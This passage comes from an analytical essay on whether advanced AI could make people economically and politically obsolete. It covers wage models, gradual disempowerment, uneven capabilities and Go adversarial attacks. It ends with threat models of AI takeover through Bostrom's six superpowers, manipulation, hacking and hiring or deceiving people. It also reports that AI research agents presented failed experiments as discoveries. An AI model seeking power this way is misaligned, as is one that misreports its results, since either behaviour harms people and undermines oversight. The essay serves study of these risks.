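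A worker then earns the value of the computing power needed to replace her, measured in the task where replacing her takes the most. In the earlier example, a visit takes one-twentieth of an AI hour and a report takes one-hundredth, so at $1 per AI hour she earns 5 cents. People whose supplementary work nobody automates earn even less than their replacement would cost. Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's conclusion that most jobs are not important enough to be worth automating. This offers little reassurance, since in his model people keep such work because so many are available to do it that they are cheaper than the computing power.

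Labour's share of income falls towards zero even though wages do not. An hour's work by a hundred carers is equivalent to five hours of AI work. If the economy also has 1,000 AI hours, the carers produce about 0.5% of the total, and if it has 100,000, they produce about 0.005%. By Restrepo's figures, today's computers are far from this point. They can perform about 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, while billions of human brains, at 10<sup>15</sup> or more each, can together perform thousands of times as many. But he cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10<sup>54</sup> operations a second, which would make the human contribution negligible.

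In Restrepo's model, average wages end up higher than before AGI, and he does not predict mass poverty. The carer's position is similar, since her 5 cents buys as much care as before and more reports. Some workers could still lose a lot. A surgeon who is well paid because few people can operate would earn only what it cost to run the machine that replaced her. Korinek and Suh also find that if production depends on something nobody can make more of, such as minerals, growth stalls and wages collapse. Whether people could live on what they earned therefore depends as much on the price of land, food and energy as on what machines can do.

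### Bottlenecks that might keep people valuable

Other economists, including Charles Jones, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, emphasise that the tasks that are hardest to improve can limit the growth of the whole economy. Suppose a new drug takes four years of laboratory work and six years of clinical trials. If AI reduces the laboratory work to a day, the drug still takes six years, which is only about 1.7 times faster. The people who run trials become more valuable, because their work now limits how quickly new drugs can be developed. More generally, if 10% of the time a process takes cannot be reduced, speeding up the rest can make the whole process at most ten times faster.

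Both wage models include this effect, which is why wages in the table rise at first. The disagreement is about how long it lasts. Restrepo's first premise is that enough computing power can do any kind of work, which rules out a permanent bottleneck. If there were even one essential task that machines could never do, the people who did it would keep a share in the benefits of growth.

The jobs most likely to stay with people are those where human contact is valued. Restrepo replies that a large amount of computing power could make up for the missing "human touch". He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI system matched the best therapists, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired. He also asks whether parents would refuse a better diagnosis for a sick child because a machine had made it. His argument is convincing for medicine, where patients mostly want to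 get well, but less so for priests and judges, because a congregation or a defendant may care that a person is doing the job. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and calculate that enough of them could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything.

A bottleneck also has to employ a lot of people to protect workers in general. If running clinical trials took rare skills, a few thousand specialists might become very rich while everyone else competed with machines. Korinek and Suh find this pattern when workers in their model differ in skill. A shrinking group of superstars earns ever more, and most of the workforce loses out.

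### What employment studies show so far

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds no evidence of economy-wide job losses from AI in records from the payroll company ADP, which cover between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at the firms in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the 20% of occupations most exposed to AI.

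Young workers fared worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs. Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them with the work.

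Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap without claiming that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared, and that remote work is a more likely cause. In the ADP data, however, the gap persists after controlling for remote work.

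In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no jump in unemployment among American graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026. They put the rate for June to August at 7.3%, according to reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*, a Greek news story about the study. TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* gives a range of 6.3% to 7.8% for summers since 2022. When Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but there was still no statistically significant increase in 2026.

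The two studies can both be right. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a café counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's figures, but lowers the number of young programmers in the payroll data. Other research is also mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment, and another study that found a 5.2% fall in writers' monthly earnings on an online job platform four months after ChatGPT's release.

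None of this tests the wage models, which are about machines that can do all or nearly all human work. Stable employment in 2026 fits the view that bottlenecks will last, but it also fits the early rows of the table, where wages are still rising.

### Gradual disempowerment

A country whose citizens earned very little from work could still tax AI companies and share out the money, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that citizens might lose the power to insist on it. Institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think the more important reason is that institutions need people to do the work. This reason is easy to overlook because no government or economy has ever managed without human labour.

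People influence the economy by earning and spending. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply coffee because customers have wages to spend on it. If AI systems did the work, the money would go to their owners (or, in some scenarios, to systems that in effect owned themselves), and businesses would produce what those buyers wanted. Strikes would lose their force because employers could use machines instead, and boycotts would matter less because ordinary customers would have less money to withhold.

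Companies would not have to plan any of this. A firm that waited for a manager to approve each decision would lose business to a faster competitor that let its AI system decide. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human staff, but have few equivalent costs for AI systems. Students might avoid training for jobs that they expected machines to take, which would leave employers with fewer skilled people to hire and another reason to automate.

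Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people become richer but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI businesses outbid them for scarce resources, as in Moravec's forecast. In such a world, entertainment might be almost free while housing is unaffordable.

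Culture has always needed people too. Ideas and customs spread from person to person, and those that badly harm a community tend to disappear with it. A sect whose members starved themselves would not last long. If AI systems wrote, recommended and passed on most of what people read and watched, a harmful idea could spread without a healthy human community to sustain it. AI systems could also test thousands of versions of a message to find the most persuasive. People took decades to learn to deal with spam and social media, and would have much less time to adapt to these changes.

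The paper's example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared its outbursts, journalists wrote about them, and those texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in unrelated models. Sydney did little harm and spread largely because people found it fascinating, so it only weakly illustrates a culture that no longer depends on people. The argument about culture is harder to test than the one about wages. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that culture shapes what people want, which makes it hard to tell when it has stopped serving them.

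Governments have depended on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive. A ruler who wants a productive workforce has to educate it, and one who wants a motivated army may have to grant its soldiers political rights. A government that got its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to do either. Automated police would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Competition between countries would make it harder to limit automation, because a state that kept humans in charge of its defences might be slower than its rivals. Elections could continue, but ministers might depend on AI systems to draft laws and explain existing ones.

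The nearest real example is the rentier state, a country that lives on income such as oil revenue and does not need to tax its people much. Kulveit and colleagues cite such states as evidence that governments become less accountable when they do not need citizens' money. Norway is an exception. It was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one despite its enormous oil wealth, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall. But Norway still taxes its citizens and employs them in its army and civil service, so it does not show whether democracy would survive if the state needed neither their taxes nor their work.

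### How losses in one area spread to the others

Kulveit and colleagues think the influence that institutions have on one another can do harm as easily as good. People might use one institution to correct another, for instance by voting for laws that protect wages. But a company that saves money by replacing its staff can spend some of it on lobbying for looser rules and on advertising that makes automation seem normal. If that works, the company can replace more people and spend more on lobbying. The tobacco industry spent money this way for decades to influence governments and public attitudes.

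Measures to protect people can create new weaknesses by making them rely more on the government, which might itself be becoming less responsive to them. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would no longer be poor, but the government would be supporting them instead of needing their taxes. If it restricted manipulative AI content, it would gain more control over what citizens see and believe.

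These connections could also work in people's favour. Voters who still had influence could pass laws that preserved their incomes, and use those incomes to defend their political rights. The pessimistic conclusion therefore also depends on companies, governments and individuals all having growing incentives to rely on AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that they do and give plausible examples, but they do not measure how strong the incentives are compared with public resistance. They propose tracking, among other things, AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

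Making individual AI systems obedient would not be enough to prevent this outcome, because it could happen even if every system did exactly what its user asked. The paper quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who personally estimates a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI in a way that leads to extinction.

### The obsolescence regime

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog *Planned Obsolescence* with the journalist Kelsey Piper, uses the term "obsolescence regime" for a situation in which people have to rely on AI to compete. A chief executive without AI advisers would lose to rivals who had them, and a general without them would lose battles. Both could come to rely on AI in this way while keeping their jobs.

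The concept explains why people might keep using AI even after they became uneasy about it. The directors of an investment bank whose AI systems choose its trades could switch them off at any time, but the bank would start losing money that afternoon and clients would leave within weeks. A regulator could help by imposing the same limit on every bank in the country, but foreign banks might then take the business. As more organisations came to depend on AI, an agreement to stop would have to include more of them, and each would lose more by stopping.

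People can depend on a technology without losing control. Hospitals need electricity, but their staff still decide whom to treat. In the obsolescence regime, however, people would depend on AI for judgement, including about whether to keep trusting it. They would be better off if they could check its advice or compare answers from AI systems from different developers.

### Whether people could keep their wealth and power

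*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes several accounts of gradual disempowerment for all assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. If progress stopped while important work still needed people, employers and governments would still depend on them. The scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues does not require fast or sudden progress, so a ten-year delay would postpone it without preventing it. A permanent plateau or a lasting political decision to stop would be a real answer to their argument.

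People might also stay rich as owners. In Restrepo's model, nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power, so a population that owned it would do very well. Suppose the 100 carers in the earlier example held equal shares in 100,000 AI hours. If only a tenth of the $1 price were profit, each carer would receive $100 from her shares for every 5 cents she earned from visits. A government could do something similar by buying shares in AI companies for a public fund and paying everyone a dividend.

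Most people own very little, though, so this would require an enormous transfer of wealth, preferably while workers still had enough bargaining power to demand it. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital does not preserve power when technology changes quickly. The English landed aristocracy was in a very strong position when the Industrial Revolution began, but it still lost power to industrial entrepreneurs. Modern investors have an advantage over those aristocrats because they can buy funds that automatically include successful new companies. But this helps only if those companies sell shares to the public and the government keeps enforcing investors' rights through the courts, which it might not do if it no longer needed them.

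The remaining option is for people to keep power by law. Legislators could require human judges, forbid AI systems from owning property, or limit how fast companies replace their staff. Korinek and Suh calculate that slowing automation on the way to AGI could bring workers significant gains, but the economy would give up a growing fraction of its potential output. Kulveit and colleagues regard most such rules as stopgaps that could buy time to find something more durable, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them, and countries that adopt strict rules may fall behind those that do not. They think the rules would need international coordination.

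Expensive rules sometimes last. Rich countries have banned most child labour for generations, although some employers would profit from it. Pensioners are a better precedent for keeping power without being economically useful. They do little paid work, yet in many democracies they vote in large numbers and governments are afraid to cut their pensions. However, the state still needs the workers they live among, and those workers have parents and expect to retire themselves. Nobody knows whether a whole population could keep the same protection if none of its members were needed.

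## Systems that are superhuman at some tasks and weak at others

The argument for human obsolescence begins with a system that surpasses people across a broad range of abilities. Critics object that ability has many dimensions, so a system could be ahead of people on most of them and still lack one it needs to succeed. Suppose taking power required ten skills, and a system had a 99% chance of succeeding at each of nine but only a 5% chance at the tenth. If these chances were independent, its overall chance of success would be about 4.6%, and perfecting the other nine skills would raise it only to 5%.

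A system that met Bostrom's definition would have no such gap, because it would far exceed people in virtually all domains. The objection therefore concerns whether anyone will build such a system and how much people should fear the uneven systems that come first.

A system can fall short in four ways. It may lack a skill, or have the skill but use it unreliably. It may have a flaw that an opponent can exploit. Or it may do the job well but cost too much to run. Since 2024, AI developers have made rapid progress on missing skills, reliability and cost. Exploitable flaws have been much harder to fix, at least in the board game Go, where the evidence is clearest.

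### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his website The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly claims that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence is not a single dimension. If it were, he argues, zoologists could rank the intelligence of a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla, but they have no evidence for such a ranking. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person. Kelly expects AI to be similarly uneven. Machines as a class can outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task, and he predicts that with AI, too, "no one entity will do all we do better".

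*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, finds his essay unconvincing. Levels of intelligence can be compared even if intelligence has many dimensions. A decathlete who beats another in all ten events is the better athlete, however the events are weighted. "Smarter than humans" could likewise mean better than humans on every dimension that matters.

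Kelly's prediction that no machine will achieve this is the stronger part of his case. He bases it on the engineering maxim that nobody can optimise everything at once, so a general tool performs worse than specialised ones. Goldfeder and colleagues make the same point about evolution, where an organism suited to many environments never has the ideal traits for any of them.

AI has not followed this rule very closely. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* notes that models trained simply to predict the next word of web text overtook specialised programs at many language tasks. A general system can also write its own specialised programs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how OpenAI's Astra model wrote new software for each unfamiliar game it played. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict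 patrols. A language model may always lose to a dedicated chess program when playing unaided, but it can run such a program to choose its moves.

### What correlated test scores can show

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and attributed this to a general factor he called *g*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe such correlations, not the number of things a person can do. He applies the same kind of analysis to AI, with 39 models in place of the schoolchildren and 14 benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) in place of the school subjects.

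Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has found similar correlations. Its *Benchmark correlations* compares how different benchmarks rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The median correlation is 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type (such as two coding tests), and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

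Epoch also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The first sum captured about half the variation and gave positive weight to every benchmark that contributed much to it. The second was only borderline significant. It combined strength at operating a computer with weakness at vision and advanced mathematics, and Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it.

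So models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, contrary to the strongest reading of Kelly's claim. But some of this correlation comes from progress over time. Newer models beat older ones at almost everything, so two abilities can improve together even if neither contributes to the other. Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations for this reason.

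A high correlation is also compatible with extreme unevenness, as these invented scores show:

| | Mathematics | Running a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Model from 2024 | 40 | 5 |
| Model from 2025 | 70 | 10 |
| Model from 2026 | 95 | 15 |
| Typical person | 30 | 80 |

Both tests rank the three models in the same order, so the correlation is perfect, but the newest model is far better than a person at mathematics and would still bankrupt the shop. The general factor describes how models differ from one another, so it doesn't address the objection to premise 1, which is about how models differ from people. Real scores have a similar pattern. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy, but skilled people without the relevant training do no better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Many models have done well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles, so no single scale can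 rank both people and models correctly on both kinds of test.

Researchers disagree on how many factors separate the models. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 analyses, one that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another that found only one. It argues that such results depend on a set of tests that covers most aspects of intelligence, which took psychologists decades to develop for people.

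The cause of the correlations matters more than their size. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and raising it improves them at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each separately because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch regards the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It sees stronger evidence in the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data. General progress should close today's gaps as a side effect if the world is deep, whereas someone has to pay to close each gap if it is contingent.

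### Mathematics and games without instructions

In the summer of 2026 the best models were conspicuously weak at some tasks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement that GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly on a set of simple games even though it had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of games that come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the aim and plan how to achieve it. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and reports that people can solve every game. When it released the benchmark in March 2026, no leading model scored above 1%.

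Much of this gap closed within six months. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Sol scored 7.8% on ARC Prize's Standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same harness in September, and 99.9% on a second harness that uses features OpenAI designed for its own models.

The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses conversations that grow too long. In that harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting at "none", well above its best Standard score. Much of its apparent inability to understand new games therefore came from the limits on its memory.

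ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers on equal terms, and 62.7% is the right figure for that comparison. The 99.9% figure seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the human players kept their memories. It is also more relevant for assessing danger, since a developer would use whichever software worked best.

Astra also learned quickly. In a run on the second harness, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

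Progress in mathematics took a little longer. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that Epoch AI launched in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. By September 2026 Astra had scored 98%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, although Epoch had corrected and shortened the set, so the two figures are not exactly comparable. Sceptics who pointed to either test as evidence of a lasting limit were proved wrong within about a year. However, a computer can check the answers to both tests, which makes it easier for developers to train a model on similar problems.

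### Reliability on longer tasks

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures reliability by comparing models with people paid to do the same work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. At the 80% horizon, it should succeed four times out of five.

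The tasks a model completes half the time can be much longer than those it completes reliably. Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long. If its odds are even on a 16-hour task, they are four to one (80%) on a four-hour task, and it reaches 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, succeeds 50% of the time on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks of about 25 minutes. METR does not report a task length for 99% success because that would require many more tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

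Some of the failures in these figures reflect a missing ability rather than a lapse. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model several times and choosing the best answer would help only with the mixed group, because the tasks it always failed required something it could not do.

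The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and later estimates are closer to four months. If the 50% horizon is four times the 80% horizon, models go from a 50% to an 80% success rate on a typical task after two doublings, or six to eight months. Models therefore become reliable at any given task fairly quickly, but they remain unreliable at the hardest tasks they can do, because developers keep making them capable of harder ones.

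These trends are becoming harder to measure. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer, and METR considers measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one statistical mistake reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR assessed the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it. Horizons in other fields have grown at similar rates from different starting points, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

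### Good engineering and poor judgement

Research is among the least clearly defined kinds of office work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect changes in a table's data that could mislead a model. For each question, an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 worth of model use and rented processors to do the research and write a paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for the conference.

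They rejected both. On a scale of 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the other got a 1.

The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers, with human help only for logistical problems such as a bug in the agent software. Of the 11 study collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve.

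The agents' judgement was much worse. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents began with sensible ideas, abandoned the ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and presented the failures as discoveries. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, objected that a few failed tests could not show that no such method would work. The agents had a separate AI reviewer, which found many of the same faults and never recommended acceptance. They responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of changing the research. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

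Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, which could have biased them against a different approach. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced similar failures, so the result does not depend on a single model. But both models are older than Astra, and the weakness may not last longer than the gap on ARC-AGI-3 did.

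This weakness is relevant to the idea of an intelligence explosion. If progress in AI depends on choosing good questions and recognising dead ends, agents like these would speed up human researchers without replacing them. If it depends mostly on improving scores that a computer can calculate, the agents may already have many of the abilities they need. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier AI development is of each kind.

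### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

A system that reliably beats ordinary opponents can also have no defence against one who knows its flaw. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* predicts that even within a single field, AI systems will combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make. The best-documented example comes from Go, a game in which two players place stones on a grid and capture each other's by surrounding them. Programs overtook the best human players in the 2010s.

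Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The new program practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how that copy would respond to any position. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level, after training with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

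The attacker loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. A person would easily see the danger, but KataGo doesn't detect it until it is too late. More calculation helps only somewhat, as the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

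KataGo's developer began adding such positions to its training in December 2022, and later versions never lost to the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new attackers against these versions and tried two defences of their own. In one, they put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and repair. The final version won nearly every game against attackers it had already faced, but not against new ones.

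| Version of KataGo | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No defence (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on known attacks (December 2023) | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on known attacks (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |

The attacker that won 81% of its games used less than 5% as much computing power as the defender. Tseng and colleagues' other defence replaced KataGo's neural network with one of a different design, but it lost to the same kind of attack. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, KataGo's developer said the differences between these variations probably mean little. The programs seem to have one underlying flaw that extra training hides but does not correct.

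The defences helped KataGo win about half of its games against new attackers when it calculated deeply enough. But reaching that level took almost a year and a half, even though Go has simple rules, a perfect record of every move and no limit on practice. Opponents would have far more ways to attack an AI system acting in the world.

This offers limited encouragement to people who hope to resist a superintelligence. The researchers found the flaw by having one program play enormous numbers of games against an opponent that never changed. A developer could test its own system this way before releasing it, but a government fighting a hostile system might have no copy to practise on and might get only one attempt. Such flaws could also endanger people who relied on a friendly system, because criminals could exploit them.

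### The price of superhuman performance

OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 a puzzle to run on the first ARC-AGI test in December 2024, and later models have scored higher for less than a dollar a puzzle.

New abilities often start out expensive. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 at a cost of $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. For the price of Astra's run, ARC Prize could have paid people to complete more than a thousand games, far more than the test contains. It also calculates that the electricity needed to power a human brain would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game, although employers have to pay people wages, not just the cost of that energy.

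High cost is the weakness that least supports critics of premise 1, because developers can reduce it without discovering anything new about intelligence. Astra's run with better memory management was cheaper and more successful than its run on the Standard harness.

### Whether the gaps close one after another

Defenders of premise 1 can accept that ability is uneven and still reach the same conclusion. They argue that AI systems overtake people at different tasks in different years, and keep improving at the tasks where they are already ahead. By the time a system matches people at the last task, it will be far above human level at almost everything else. For example, a computer first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, and the best programs would now take more than 99% of the points against any human. If AI systems mastered their last missing skill in 2030, they would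 have been ahead at chess for 33 years. There might never be a general system only about as good as a person, and the first AGI would already be close to superintelligence.

Recent events fit this pattern. Sol was solving open problems in mathematics while it still played simple games poorly, so Astra was already far better than most people at mathematics by the time it mastered the games. On this view, unevenness delays superintelligence but makes it arrive more suddenly. People who saw a system fail at something easy might reasonably feel safe until shortly before it surpassed them.

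The reply depends on the last gap closing. In what Epoch calls a contingent world, closing it requires developers to find and pay for suitable training data for each skill. Research judgement may be hard to train this way, because no computer can score a research question quickly and reliably. The Go program KataGo was already far stronger than any human when researchers discovered its blind spot, and further gains in average strength did not remove it. Exploitable flaws could therefore persist for years after a system had surpassed people on every ordinary test.

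The meaning of "far above human level" is also unclear. Epoch combines benchmark results into a single index, using the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates the ability of models and the difficulty of tests on one scale. But *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the distances on such a scale depend on modelling assumptions, much as the gap between IQs of 85 and 100 need not equal the gap between 115 and 130. Some tasks also have a ceiling. A system that already reads X-rays perfectly cannot get any better at it while its other skills catch up.

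However, a system may not need to overcome its weaknesses if people can make up for them. An agent with poor research judgement can work for a scientist with good judgement, and together they may outperform any laboratory that lacks such an agent. The scientist would still have a job, but she would no longer need to hire engineers for the work the agent does. A company or government could gain an advantage over its rivals with a very uneven system by having its own staff do whatever the system does badly. The same weaknesses would be a much greater obstacle for an AI system acting against humanity, because it would have to find people willing to help it or deceive others into helping.

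## Which abilities would be enough for dominance

A gap in an AI system's abilities protects people only if the system needs the missing ability and cannot get it some other way. A system that cannot drive can call a taxi, but one that cannot tell a good plan from a bad one is harder to help, because it would also struggle to tell good advisers from bad ones. Judging how dangerous a system with uneven abilities is requires knowing which abilities power depends on, and which of them money or persuasion can replace.

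### Bostrom's six superpowers

In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six kinds of task that matter most for gaining power. A system that is good enough at one of them has the corresponding "cognitive superpower". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, paraphrases the list in his essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. The right-hand column below adds examples of how a system might make up for lacking each superpower.

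| Superpower | What it would bring | What might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | Better versions of every other ability | Human AI researchers, if the system can pay or persuade them |
| Strategy | Plans that succeed against clever opponents | Human advisers, if the system can recognise good advice |
| Social manipulation | Human helpers | Money to pay them |
| Hacking | Other people's computers, funds and secrets | Insiders who already have access |
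| Technological research | New weapons and other inventions | Money to buy existing technology |
| Economic production | Wealth | Theft, or gifts from supporters |

Bostrom claims that a system with the first superpower, skill at AI research, could use it to gain the other five. For example, a system that was excellent at AI research but bad at understanding people could design a successor that understood them better. On this view, poor skill at AI research is the only weakness in an AI that would protect people for long, and AI companies are trying hard to remove it.

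Other abilities might serve as a starting point. An extremely persuasive system could get human researchers to improve it, and a very profitable one could pay them to. Strategy is the hardest of the six to replace, since someone has to decide whom to hire and whose advice to follow. Some weak kings ruled well through able ministers, but many others chose their ministers badly.

AI research can supply a missing ability only if a person or machine knows how to produce it. Extra training did not remove a blind spot in the Go program KataGo, for example. Skill with people may be harder to produce, because practising on people is slow. A system that improved itself over a weekend would have to learn about people almost entirely from records. The forum post *Not all capabilities will be created equal* raises this as a possible limit, though its author doubts it would hold.

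### Strategically superhuman agents

The same post proposes that people worried about AI should watch for "strategically superhuman" agents instead of AGI or superintelligence. A strategically superhuman agent is an AI agent that is "better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action". The relevant skills are those of outstanding chief executives, military officers and statesmen. These skills include predicting what individuals and groups will do, persuading people, building coalitions, and acquiring resources through multi-year plans that change with circumstances.

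Many abilities are missing from this list because a system could pay or persuade people to do what it cannot. In the author's example, a system too clumsy to turn a Rubik's Cube can hire somebody who is good at it. A system could therefore fall well short of AGI, on most definitions, and still outmanoeuvre every government. The author expects AI agents to pose existential risks no earlier than they reach human-level strategic ability, but probably soon afterwards. If such an agent had goals incompatible with human interests, and nobody could understand and limit its abilities, people would become "more like pawns than players".

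Hiring, however, can only give a system abilities that people already have. A system that needed better weapons than any army possessed would have to invent them or organise people to do so. Employees can also ask questions, resign or go to the police. Ordinary companies manage these risks, but they operate openly and have the law on their side.

Critics in the comments under the post focused on resources. One imagined building a small agent on a laptop, with incompatible goals and no limits on its abilities but very little money, and argued that humanity would presumably survive it. The author replied that strategic ability depends on an agent's situation, so the laptop agent would count as strategically superhuman only if it had the means to rival the most capable human groups. The critic answered that even those groups are not very powerful without resources, but accepted that a system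 with superior strategy and $10 billion could do a fair amount of damage.

The author's reply saves the definition by making power part of it, as the Sanders and Casar bill does with its power test. The definition therefore cannot help anyone predict which agents will obtain resources to begin with, and it excludes the interesting case of a system with excellent judgement but no money.

Another commenter pointed out that the human standard rises as people get better tools. An agent would have to beat generals and ministers who use AI themselves, and it might never do so however capable it became. The author agreed that people could in principle stay ahead this way but did not expect it, because AI systems could use most of the same tools. Brain implants and genetic enhancement might be exceptions, since they would improve people themselves.

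No existing test measures strategic ability as a whole, but researchers have tested several of its parts. Sienicki and Sienicki warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) against treating exceptional performance on a cognitive task as evidence of a complete path to extinction. They add that an AI system can be hard to control without surpassing people in every domain.

### Persuasion

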